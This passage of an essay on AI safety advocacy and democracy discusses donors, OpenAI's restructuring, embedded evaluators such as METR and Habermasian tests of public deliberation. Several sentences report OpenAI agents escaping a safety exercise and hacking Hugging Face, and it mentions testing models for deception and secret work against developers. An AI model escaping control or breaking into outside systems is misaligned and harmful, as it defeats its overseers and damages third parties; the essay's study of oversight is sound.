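The usual reply is that nearly every movement has had patrons. In the 1830s the silk merchant Arthur Tappan and his brother Lewis paid for much of the work of the American Anti-Slavery Society. Within a few years the society had hundreds of local branches, and nobody would now say that the Tappans invented opposition to slavery. In 1840 the members split over whether women could hold office in it. The side in favor won, the Tappans left, and the society continued for another thirty years.

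Asking whether supporters can overrule a donor, and whether the concern would survive without the money, is more useful than asking only who pays. The answers vary across the safety movement. Most research institutes and policy groups have staff and donors but no voting members, so nobody could overrule their donors as the abolitionists overruled the Tappans. Many of these groups would close if the grants ended. But polls by organisations with no stake in the matter find the same wish for regulation that advocates report, and volunteers were already protesting outside DeepMind's office when there were only two of them. Donors may have funded the work behind many of the specific demands, but their money can't explain most of the concern about AI.

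Industry groups do worse by the same standard. Leading the Future went a quarter without even a twenty-dollar donation, which a group with a real following should be able to attract. Its founders wanted to discourage AI regulation, while polls consistently find that most people want more of it. Here too, the source of the money doesn't show whether the concerns are real. The open-source developers who objected to SB 1047 had good reason to worry about liability, and would have worried without help from a super PAC.

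On both sides, donors and consultants choose which candidates the super PACs support, and voters first hear of a group when they see its advertisements. Anthropic announced its gift, so people could take its interests into account, but dark money groups on either side don't disclose their donors.

Habermas distinguishes actors who emerge from the public from actors who merely use it, but this distinction doesn't separate safety advocates from the industry. The people who organised against data centres in their own towns are probably the clearest case of the first kind. They had to find each other, persuade their neighbours and win a vote, and the national groups took up the issue afterwards. PauseAI's volunteers also had to build a following, though their alarm came from experts. Leading the Future is a clear case of the second kind, because it had its money and its aims before it had any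 supporters. Public First is closer to Leading the Future than to the people in those towns, even if more voters agree with it. ControlAI is in between. It has professional staff and wealthy backers, but legislators sign its statement under their own names and can be asked to defend it.

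## Demands for outside oversight of AI companies

Students in Boston planned to use the October 2026 walkout to call for "greater public oversight" of AI. The phrase is easy to support because it doesn't specify who would oversee the companies. Members of the public can do it if they can see what a company is doing and object in time. Elected or appointed officials can do it on the public's behalf, using powers that voters ultimately control. Courts can make a company obey the law, but only if someone with the right to sue does so. Experts can interpret a company's internal records, but AI companies have mostly chosen which experts see them. Since 2024, safety advocates have appealed to the public, officials and courts, but experts have had much more access to the companies than anyone else.

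### What employees asked for in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and argued that companies knew much more about these risks than they were required to disclose. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

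Confidentiality agreements made this difficult. Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign one lost their equity. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

The signatories asked companies for four promises, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted in full. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They would let staff criticise them openly, as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

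The public is the last to hear about anything confidential. An engineer who found that her company had cut a safety test short to meet a launch date would first tell the board, a regulator and an expert body. The public would hear about it only if one of these disclosed it, or if all of them did nothing and she went to the press. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but under it "accountable to the public" mostly means accountable to officials and specialists.

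### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business when it became one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Investors reportedly balked at this arrangement after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The company then planned to take the business out of the nonprofit's control and turn it into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

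In April 2025, former employees, law professors, Nobel laureates and nonprofit leaders asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 signatories, nine of them former OpenAI employees. They relied on charity law, which requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. Ordinary citizens usually can't sue a charity for breaking this rule, so the attorney general enforces it.

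OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that building such an AI is not itself the mission. If delaying a model would be better for humanity, a board bound by the mission ought to delay it, even if a competitor gets ahead. The directors of an ordinary company would also have to consider what the delay would cost investors.

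The campaigners were worried about catastrophe. Nisan Stiennon, who had worked at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by NBC DFW that the company might one day build technology "that could get us all killed". This worry led the campaigners to a question about power. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the issue was "who owns and controls this technology once it's created" (Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*). Critics say that talk of safety pushes this question aside, but these safety advocates were asking it.

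On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not For Private Gain replied that this might be an improvement but that OpenAI had given too few details to tell. In October both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025) credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. Jennings had begun her review more than a year earlier, well before the April letter, so the campaign probably deserves only part of the credit.

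Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The most important requires the new company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. The campaigners considered the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

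Of the cases here, this comes closest to enforceable public oversight. Bonta and Jennings are elected officials who could have taken OpenAI to court, and they used that position to get terms the company hadn't offered. However, they negotiated in private, and the public saw the terms only after the deal was done. The safety concession also leaves OpenAI's directors to decide what is safe. An attorney general could go to court if the directors ignored the mission, but would first have to find out that this had happened.

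### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While officials were examining OpenAI, the company sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. Musk had helped to found OpenAI and now ran a competitor. According to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, OpenAI wanted information about the nonprofits' donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg. Six of the seven had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh, Encode, had co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53. It had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments but denied any contact with him.

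In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Nathan Calvin's dinner with his wife to deliver two subpoenas, one for Encode, where Calvin was general counsel, and one for Calvin himself, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin said the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg didn't exist, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #15*.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, received a similar demand. Briefly's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* notes that the group had collected more than 10,000 signatures on a letter asking OpenAI to be open about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston said that if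 the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that every insurer he approached for legal cover afterwards turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine. He said several groups had started criticising the restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know whether they had coordinated with Musk and who was funding them. He also said sending a deputy was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how to make it consistent with other rules.

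Kwon's concern about the money was reasonable, because the public would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for the campaign. But a company doesn't need to read a group's letters to lawmakers to find out who its donors are. A legal dispute also costs a one-man watchdog far more, relative to its means, than it costs OpenAI. Even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone, its tactic made criticising the company riskier, and some of its own employees publicly questioned it.

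### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside experts had tested AI models for years, usually just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point is too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 came from a much earlier stage of development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. In September Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

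On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' claims about their safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that METR's team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

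OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. It insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

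| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What each agreement covers |
| What they may publish | Their own findings, with redactions in categories set in advance | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Whom they answer to | METR's own leadership | Their own organisations |

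In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the four choices but concludes that the agreed scopes fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. So "embedded" means rather different arrangements at the two companies. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and less freedom to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues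 that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under the legal standard for accountants.

Friendship can make criticism harder, but METR seems to be financially independent. It takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, and METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026. The independence of Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, is more doubtful because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or report, and no settled way to fund them.

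A government that wants its own experts to examine an AI company's model may be refused. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's state-run AI Security Institute for testing. The institute had no power to require it. Illinois law will require outside audits, but not until 2028.

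### What METR found and what Anthropic withheld

The best evidence of what such experts can do for the public is METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The report included a review of this assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI. METR's staff read the longer internal version and published their opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

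Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do much harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Since models were improving quickly, a risk that was low in July might not still be low a year later.

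Jurkovic and colleagues worked under older, stricter terms than those Anthropic announced that month. They saw only the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they made only minor changes in response to its comments. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR told readers that these examples made it think the company monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested, though readers did not learn what had gone wrong.

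METR's next assessment was more thorough, and the withholding of information mattered more. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

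They also corrected what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the internal version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from the internal numbers that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

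Journalists and voters could not have discovered this from outside, and they couldn't check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement.

### Who may see the evidence, and who decides what is acceptable

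On 27 November Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, who runs the company's British office, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

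In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) agreed that there could be a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He added that the refusal strengthened concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

White's reason is a plausible argument against publication, but Byrne had asked for a confidential copy. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating, publishing details of how Anthropic does it could speed up the race, which safety advocates don't want. Anthropic had trusted a nonprofit of its own choosing with information that it would not give to a committee of elected representatives.

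Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September for letting outsiders see much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to form their own opinion rather than trust an expert's verdict. People could then also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with picking friendly ones. Publishing the evidence would also bring in scientists who could be harmed by a catastrophe but, unlike company employees, don't stand to gain from going faster. Cotra expects their standards to balance safety and speed differently.

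This is a good but incomplete answer to the technocracy charge. Cotra understands that where to strike the balance depends on what people stand to gain or lose, so she doesn't treat it as purely technical. But the outsiders she mainly has in mind are other scientists. A shop worker also stands to be harmed by a catastrophe and has no shares in Anthropic, yet she is unlikely to read an appendix on methodology. She depends on reporters, campaigners and MPs to explain it to her and to ask the questions she would ask.

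One of those questions would be what "low" means. Suppose METR and Anthropic both put the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and call this low. Under Chauncey Starr's rule, experts should produce the number and leave the public to decide whether it is low enough to continue. Passengers wouldn't board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, but people with an incurable disease might accept the same risk from a model that could help find a cure. If a headline says that independent experts agree the risk is low, many readers will think the experts have also determined that it is low enough to continue.

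Defenders of these arrangements can reply that citizens who know nothing about the risk can't judge whether it is acceptable, and that before 2026 the companies both measured the risk and accepted it with almost no outside scrutiny. METR has made the measurement more honest and has helped elected officials do their jobs, as when its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident. But evaluators have no power over whether companies accept the risk. At present, Anthropic can continue its work even after reading that its methods are far from adequate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inspections "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

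The restructuring campaign did best on Habermas's test of mutual correction because outside complaints reached officials who could make OpenAI change its plan. Lawyers and former insiders made most of the argument, however. The evaluators and the companies have also corrected each other. METR corrected Anthropic's account of its own speed, and Anthropic's comments led METR to reword a few passages. It is much harder to find a question that METR, Apollo or Transluce is investigating because someone outside the field asked.

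Californians told pollsters that they worried about their jobs, and METR's interviews about how AI is changing work at Anthropic might indicate what will happen in other offices. A parliamentary committee would be a natural place to ask the evaluators about this and to challenge them when they call a risk low. Taking such questions would not make the evaluators any less expert. The committee would need to see the evidence first, and Byrne has asked Anthropic to send it by 11 December.

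## Does mobilising people around risks that experts defined count as democratisation?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and the marchers outside Google DeepMind share many worries about AI, but they give the public very different roles. The table compares the main cases on the five tests taken from Habermas's writings.

| Case | Origin | Openness | Argument | Mutual correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
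| SB 1047 and later state laws | Fairly good: researchers and campaigners found a senator | Good: legislators published drafts and letters | Good among organised groups, unclear among voters | Companies and advocacy groups changed the bill; citizens hardly did | A veto, then weaker laws |
| Polls | Weak: pollsters chose the questions | Mixed: most questions public, some only later | Weak: people answered alone | Almost none | Small: Wiener and Newsom went against the majorities |
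| Protests | Good: volunteers began them, though experts raised the alarm | Good: anyone can join | Mixed: slogans on the march, discussion at the assembly | Some: marchers added copyright, water and work | No pause |
| Sanders's two bills | Mixed: towns acted first on data centres, experts on superintelligence | Good: anyone can read the bills | Neither got far enough in Congress to tell | Some in the data-centre bill, little in the superintelligence ban | Neither has passed |
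| Midterm spending | Weak: donors and consultants | Mixed: super PACs name their donors, dark money groups don't | Weak: mostly advertisements | None visible | Unclear, because the Democrats won by so much |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Fairly good: former employees, professors and nonprofits | Mixed: public letters, private negotiations | Good, but mostly among lawyers and insiders | Outsiders' complaints reached OpenAI through officials | Strong: the nonprofit kept control |
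| Evaluators inside companies | Weak: the companies chose them | Mixed: public findings, withheld evidence | Good among experts | Only between evaluators and companies | Companies can carry on regardless |

Nearly all of these campaigns are weak on mutual correction. Companies, advocates and officials often changed their plans in response to one another, but seldom because an ordinary citizen had pointed out a mistake. The marches and the data-centre bill are partial exceptions, though neither has yet stopped an AI company from doing anything.

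The campaign with the clearest effect involved only a few dozen former employees, professors and nonprofit leaders. They helped to change OpenAI's plan because two attorneys general had the power to take the company to court and grounds in charity law to do so. The marchers who called for a pause in AI development did more to widen the argument, but no official had the power to grant one. The AI safety campaigns that involved the public have mostly not been the ones that got results. Local votes against data centres involved the public and got results, but few of their organisers belonged to the safety movement, and the voters were deciding about a building in their town rather than an AI model.

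The evidence is thinnest on how people reached their opinions. Reporters recorded the slogans on marchers' signs, but a slogan doesn't show whether the marcher had ever heard a good case against a pause. The campaigns' effect on legislators is also uncertain, because AI agents hacked outside companies in the same months that the campaigns grew, and a worried legislator might have acted on that news alone.

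### Who names a risk, who redefines it and who decides

The people who first name a risk may have no control over how others later describe it or what anyone does about it. Yet critics who ask whether a movement is democratic often look at who started it.

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in the open air. People couldn't see or taste the radioactive strontium that fell on pastures and got into milk, so they depended on scientists to tell them about it. In St Louis, a committee of scientists and other residents asked parents for their children's baby teeth, because the body stores strontium much as it stores calcium, and families eventually sent about 300,000. The biologist Barry Commoner and other scientists on the committee explained the danger but held that their training gave them no special right to decide whether the tests were worth it. Mothers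 marched against the tests in 1961, and in 1963 the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The treaty had other causes too, but the public had clearly come to share the scientists' worry.

Scientists also raised the alarm about gene splicing. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and others asked colleagues to pause certain experiments until they understood the dangers. The next year about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private. When Harvard then planned a new laboratory for the work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council appointed a board of residents to consider it, including a nun and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months, then recommended allowing the research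 with stricter safeguards than the federal rules required.

The ozone layer is a harder case, because the public hardly changed how experts defined the problem. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the layer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, the US government banned most of them in 1978, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. Still, it would be odd to call the Montreal agreement a defeat for democracy. Perhaps people needed less of a say because they had less to argue about. Once companies had substitutes, most people could easily give up these gases.

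A pause in AI would affect far more than the risk of extinction. It could delay new medicines, protect some jobs and destroy others, and change which companies and countries are powerful. So the public has a stronger claim to change how the question is framed than it had with spray cans.

These cases support a fairly strong argument that AI safety advocacy can count as democratisation. Habermas expected professionals and self-appointed advocates to be the first to raise such issues. If citizens could take up only the dangers they had noticed themselves, they would have to wait until somebody got hurt, and with extinction that would be too late. The residents of Cambridge showed that people can judge whether to run a risk without calculating it. Since 2023, illustrators, climate activists and a nurses' union have brought their own concerns to a subject that specialists introduced.

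### When the question comes back to the experts

The argument against calling this democratisation is that most people can only respond to questions that someone else has already written. Poll respondents pick an answer and MPs sign ControlAI's statement, but neither group can change the wording. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) criticise an extreme version of this, Google DeepMind's experimental "Habermas Machine". Its language models write statements that people with opposing views might accept. Participants rate the statements but never argue with each other, so Oleart and Palomo Hernández call the result "deliberation without citizens". They add that Habermas never made agreement the goal of deliberation.

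Signing a petition for a pause means more than that, because people can argue about it beforehand and refuse to sign. But someone who agrees that AI is dangerous but thinks a pause is the wrong answer can't say so on the form.

Some critics trace the problem to what the experts believe. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) write that thinkers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute treat human-level AI as unavoidable and want experts to govern it, "sidelining broader democratic deliberation". To represent people worried about extinction, they analyse one text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it. But MIRI wants an international "off switch", which would make little sense if it thought the technology was unavoidable.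 Tegmark's institute has also since called for public consent. Oldenburg and Papyshev's criticism of expert control is stronger, because MIRI's proposals do leave most decisions to governments and specialists.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims about machines that escape control, but little about who owns the infrastructure or how politics might affect the outcome. If the public adopted these experts' view of the danger, it would overlook the same issues. However, the review excluded blogs and books, which Bareis and colleagues note dominate the debate. The marchers in London also raised many of the missing issues when they complained about monopolies, stolen work and unelected technology companies.

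The remedies are the more serious problem, because the public would help create pressure for a rule and then leave others to decide much of what it means. SB 1047 would have had an appointed board, made up mostly of specialists, issue guidance on unreasonable risk. Sanders's superintelligence bill would let a new department end the pause by finishing its rules. Even METR, which has done more than anyone to expose Anthropic's reasoning, has no authority to decide whether the company should accept the risks identified.

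Mobilisation around an expert's warning becomes democratisation when the people it reaches can add to the warning, reject parts of it and affect what happens next. Marchers have added to the warning and legislators have affected what happens next, but hardly anyone outside government and the AI field has done both. That is a better reason to doubt these campaigns than the fact that experts started them.

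### Swyngedouw's "Apocalypse Forever?"

A movement can also involve thousands of people and still keep politics out. The geographer Erik Swyngedouw made this argument about climate change in his 2010 essay "Apocalypse Forever?". He accepts the climate science but criticises people for using it in a way he calls post-political, meaning that they may argue about methods and timetables but not about the basic arrangement of society.

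He first objects that campaigners describe climate change as a threat to humanity, which makes everybody seem to be on the same side. *Fetishisms of Apocalypse*, published in The Occupied Times, makes a similar criticism, that the prospect of catastrophe makes distinctions between "hotel room cleaners and hedge fund managers" irrelevant. But a flood threatens a cleaner in a basement flat more than an investor who can move uphill, and the two may want different things done about it.

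If all of humanity is the victim, it is hard to blame any group of people, so the blame falls on a gas. Swyngedouw compares this with nationalist populism, which holds that a healthy and united people need only expel an intruder. When the intruder is carbon dioxide, the remedy is to remove it through carbon markets, new technology and changes in what people buy. Economists and engineers can manage this without anyone asking who profits from burning fuel, or why the economy has to keep growing.

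Campaigners then take their demands to the people already in power. Earlier movements spoke for a particular group, such as workers or women, and demanded equality. A movement that speaks for humanity represents no such group, and in Swyngedouw's view it ends up asking leaders to act so that everyone else can carry on as before. It describes the disaster it wants to prevent without describing the society it wants to build. Anyone who opposes its remedy then seems to favour the disaster, so the movement is left with no opponents it can treat as legitimate.

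Swyngedouw thinks a large demonstration can be a form of consensual politics. On 5 December 2009, just before the United Nations climate talks in Copenhagen, tens of thousands of people marched through London in the Wave. In *An interview with geographer Erik Swyngedouw*, the interviewers said the marchers had seemed to support their leaders in saving the planet for them. Swyngedouw answered "Very much so" when they asked whether this was consensual politics.

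He restated the argument in 2022 in *Illiberal Climate Populism*. Global carbon emissions rose by 65% between 1990 and 2018, while politicians, campaigners and scientists built a consensus that emissions must fall. He added that for many people the catastrophe has already happened, and that warnings about the future draw attention away from those people.

Swyngedouw relies on thinkers such as Chantal Mouffe and Jacques Rancière, who see politics as conflict above all. Habermas would ask whether the marchers had weighed reasons and whether officials had to answer them. A calm, well-informed march might therefore meet Habermas's standard but not Swyngedouw's.

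### What his critics reply

Eleven days after the Wave, protesters in Copenhagen tried to enter the conference centre to hold their own assembly. In *Articulating Climate Justice in Copenhagen*, Chatterton, Featherstone and Routledge (2015) found antagonism in the protests there, along with solidarity and a concern for the commons, or shared resources. The protesters opposed the talks rather than cheering on the negotiators. The same danger led to a consensual march in one city and a confrontation in another within the same month, which suggests that fear of catastrophe doesn't decide which kind of movement people build.

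The geographer James McCarthy replies that American reformers in the early twentieth century tried to take the environment out of politics by putting scientific managers in charge of it. He calls the attempt an "utter failure", because businesses gained influence, scientists let their own politics shape their work, and the people affected resisted. He is probably right that experts can never keep a question entirely out of politics. But part of this failure was agency capture, in which companies gain control of the officials who regulate them. Critics of AI safety could therefore accept McCarthy's history and, because of it, worry more about AI regulators.

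*The Politics of the "Post-Political"* instead argues that scholars who see depoliticisation everywhere become worse at noticing chances for change. It favours the political theorist Sheldon Wolin's idea of "fugitive" democracy, in which ordinary people act together for a time but cannot make the moment last. On this view, a march could be democratic even if officials took over the next day.

### Do campaigns against AI companies escape the argument?

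Some AI safety writing fits Swyngedouw's description well. In warnings about extinction, humanity is the victim and superintelligence takes the place of carbon dioxide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that companies concerned about catastrophe are stuck in a "collective action problem", because none can safely stop while the others continue. On this account, which may well be true, the companies need a better agreement and nobody needs to defeat them.

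Other campaigners do name opponents. Irreplaceable accuses AI companies of stealing work and destroying jobs, and Sanders's data-centre bill lists the fortunes of five rich men. Pull the Plug marched behind giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg, and it says some groups suffer more than others. These campaigns have opponents and victims who are harmed unequally, both of which Swyngedouw found missing from climate politics. Opponents are also easier to name in AI, because only a few companies train the most powerful models, whereas almost everyone in a rich country burns fuel.

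Swyngedouw might still object. In a lecture hosted by a research centre on populism, he argued that radical climate campaigns also set up simplistic binaries and draw attention away from capitalism (ECPS, 2025). By that standard, a march against Musk and Zuckerberg blames two men for a race that investors would pay somebody else to run. This is a reasonable complaint about the giant heads, but it is less convincing against the data-centre bill, which would hold up construction until Congress had protected workers and given communities a veto, whoever the investors were. His position is also hard to satisfy, because if a friendly march is false consensus and an angry one is a false binary, a protest may have to oppose capitalism as a whole before he will call it political.

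His point about victims applies only partly to AI. Rich people can often buy protection from floods and heat, but not from a machine that kills everyone, so it is accurate to call the victims of extinction "humanity". Habermas thought much the same about nuclear war. But the word is misleading when the victims are the people who lose their jobs or whose neighbourhood gets the data centre.

Naming an opponent can also lead people to treat that opponent as an enemy rather than an adversary, in Mouffe's terms. This is more likely when the other side may be about to kill your children than when it wants lower taxes. The fight over SB 1047 went better, perhaps because people were arguing about particular rules. Open-source developers opposed the bill, but few people took this as a wish for catastrophe, and legislators rewrote the shutdown rule to meet the developers' objection.

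### "Listen to the science"

Climate protesters have already had a version of this dispute. In September 2019 the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg gave the US Congress a scientific report in place of prepared testimony and told members to listen to the scientists, not to her. Supporters of the slogan could reply to Swyngedouw that politicians were ignoring established facts, and that nobody can deliberate properly about a danger while pretending it isn't there. Critics answered that scientists can predict how much a given amount of carbon will warm the planet, but cannot determine who should stop flying or whether rich countries should pay poor ones.

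Extinction Rebellion's demands mixed scientific claims with political judgements. It told the government to "tell the truth" about the science and demanded net-zero emissions by 2025. Scientists could not have derived that date from measurements alone, because it also depended on how much danger and disruption people should accept. The group also wanted to go "beyond politics", by which it meant holding a citizens' assembly, although the phrase sounds like what Swyngedouw feared.

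Several scholars think that appeals to scientific consensus encourage climate denial. The political theorist Amanda Machin argues that such appeals leave people "only two alternatives: agree or reject". Gert Goeminne sees denial as a way for the politics that experts have excluded to resurface. Lievens and Kenis (2018), in *Social Constructivism and Beyond*, accept that values influence what scientists study. But they reject the idea that denial brings politics back, because they think people can't understand science as science and also describe it as a struggle between opponents. They seem right about denial, at least in practice, since someone who disputes the temperature record is arguing about facts and doesn't help settle who should pay for climate change.

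AI campaigners could conclude from this that they should defend the evidence on its merits and argue openly about the response. But telling politicians to listen to the experts is less helpful on AI than on climate, because AI experts disagree so much that politicians have to choose which ones to listen to. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many AI scientists also work for AI companies, whereas climate protesters never had to rely on oil company employees for their forecasts.

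Asking citizens instead doesn't automatically solve the problem. The 108 members of Britain's 2020 climate assembly discussed how to reach net zero by 2050, a date Parliament had already chosen. Oleart and Palomo Hernández found similar limits when they observed a European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds in 2023. Organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles, which mainly created new obstacles for older and less technical people. Staff assembled the proposals for the final vote, and the recommendations were very friendly to business.

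Oleart and Palomo Hernández would rather strengthen unions, parties and social movements than rely on assemblies of randomly chosen people, who take part as individuals with no organisation behind them. Pull the Plug might reply that it is a movement asking for an assembly, so it doesn't have to choose between the two. That reply works if the movement can help set the assembly's question, and if the assembly's members can say no to AI companies as well as advise them.

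### Judging the people who warn

Westerstrand and colleagues (2024) use a different part of Habermas's work, his account of what people commit themselves to when they speak seriously. A speaker claims that what she says is true, that she sincerely means it, and that it is right by norms her listeners can accept. If a doctor tells a patient to stop drinking, the patient might challenge the truth of what she says by answering that his liver is fine, her sincerity by saying she only wants to sell him a treatment, or the rightness of what she says by telling her his drinking is none of her business.

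Westerstrand and colleagues apply these standards to the warning that superintelligent AI is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction. They conclude that the warning fails all of them.

They argue, mainly on philosophical grounds, that AI can't threaten humanity by itself "any more than any other material object". They hold that intelligence belongs to a living person among other people and that nobody can explain it by describing the matter in a brain, so they see little hope of building it into a machine. They think language models need no understanding to calculate which words are likely to occur together.

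This part of the argument has become less convincing. The danger depends on what a system can do, and one with no understanding or inner life could still plan an attack. By 2026 the leading models arguably matched people across a broad range of tasks, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another company. This doesn't prove that extinction is likely, but the useful questions now are how capable these systems will become and whether people can control them.

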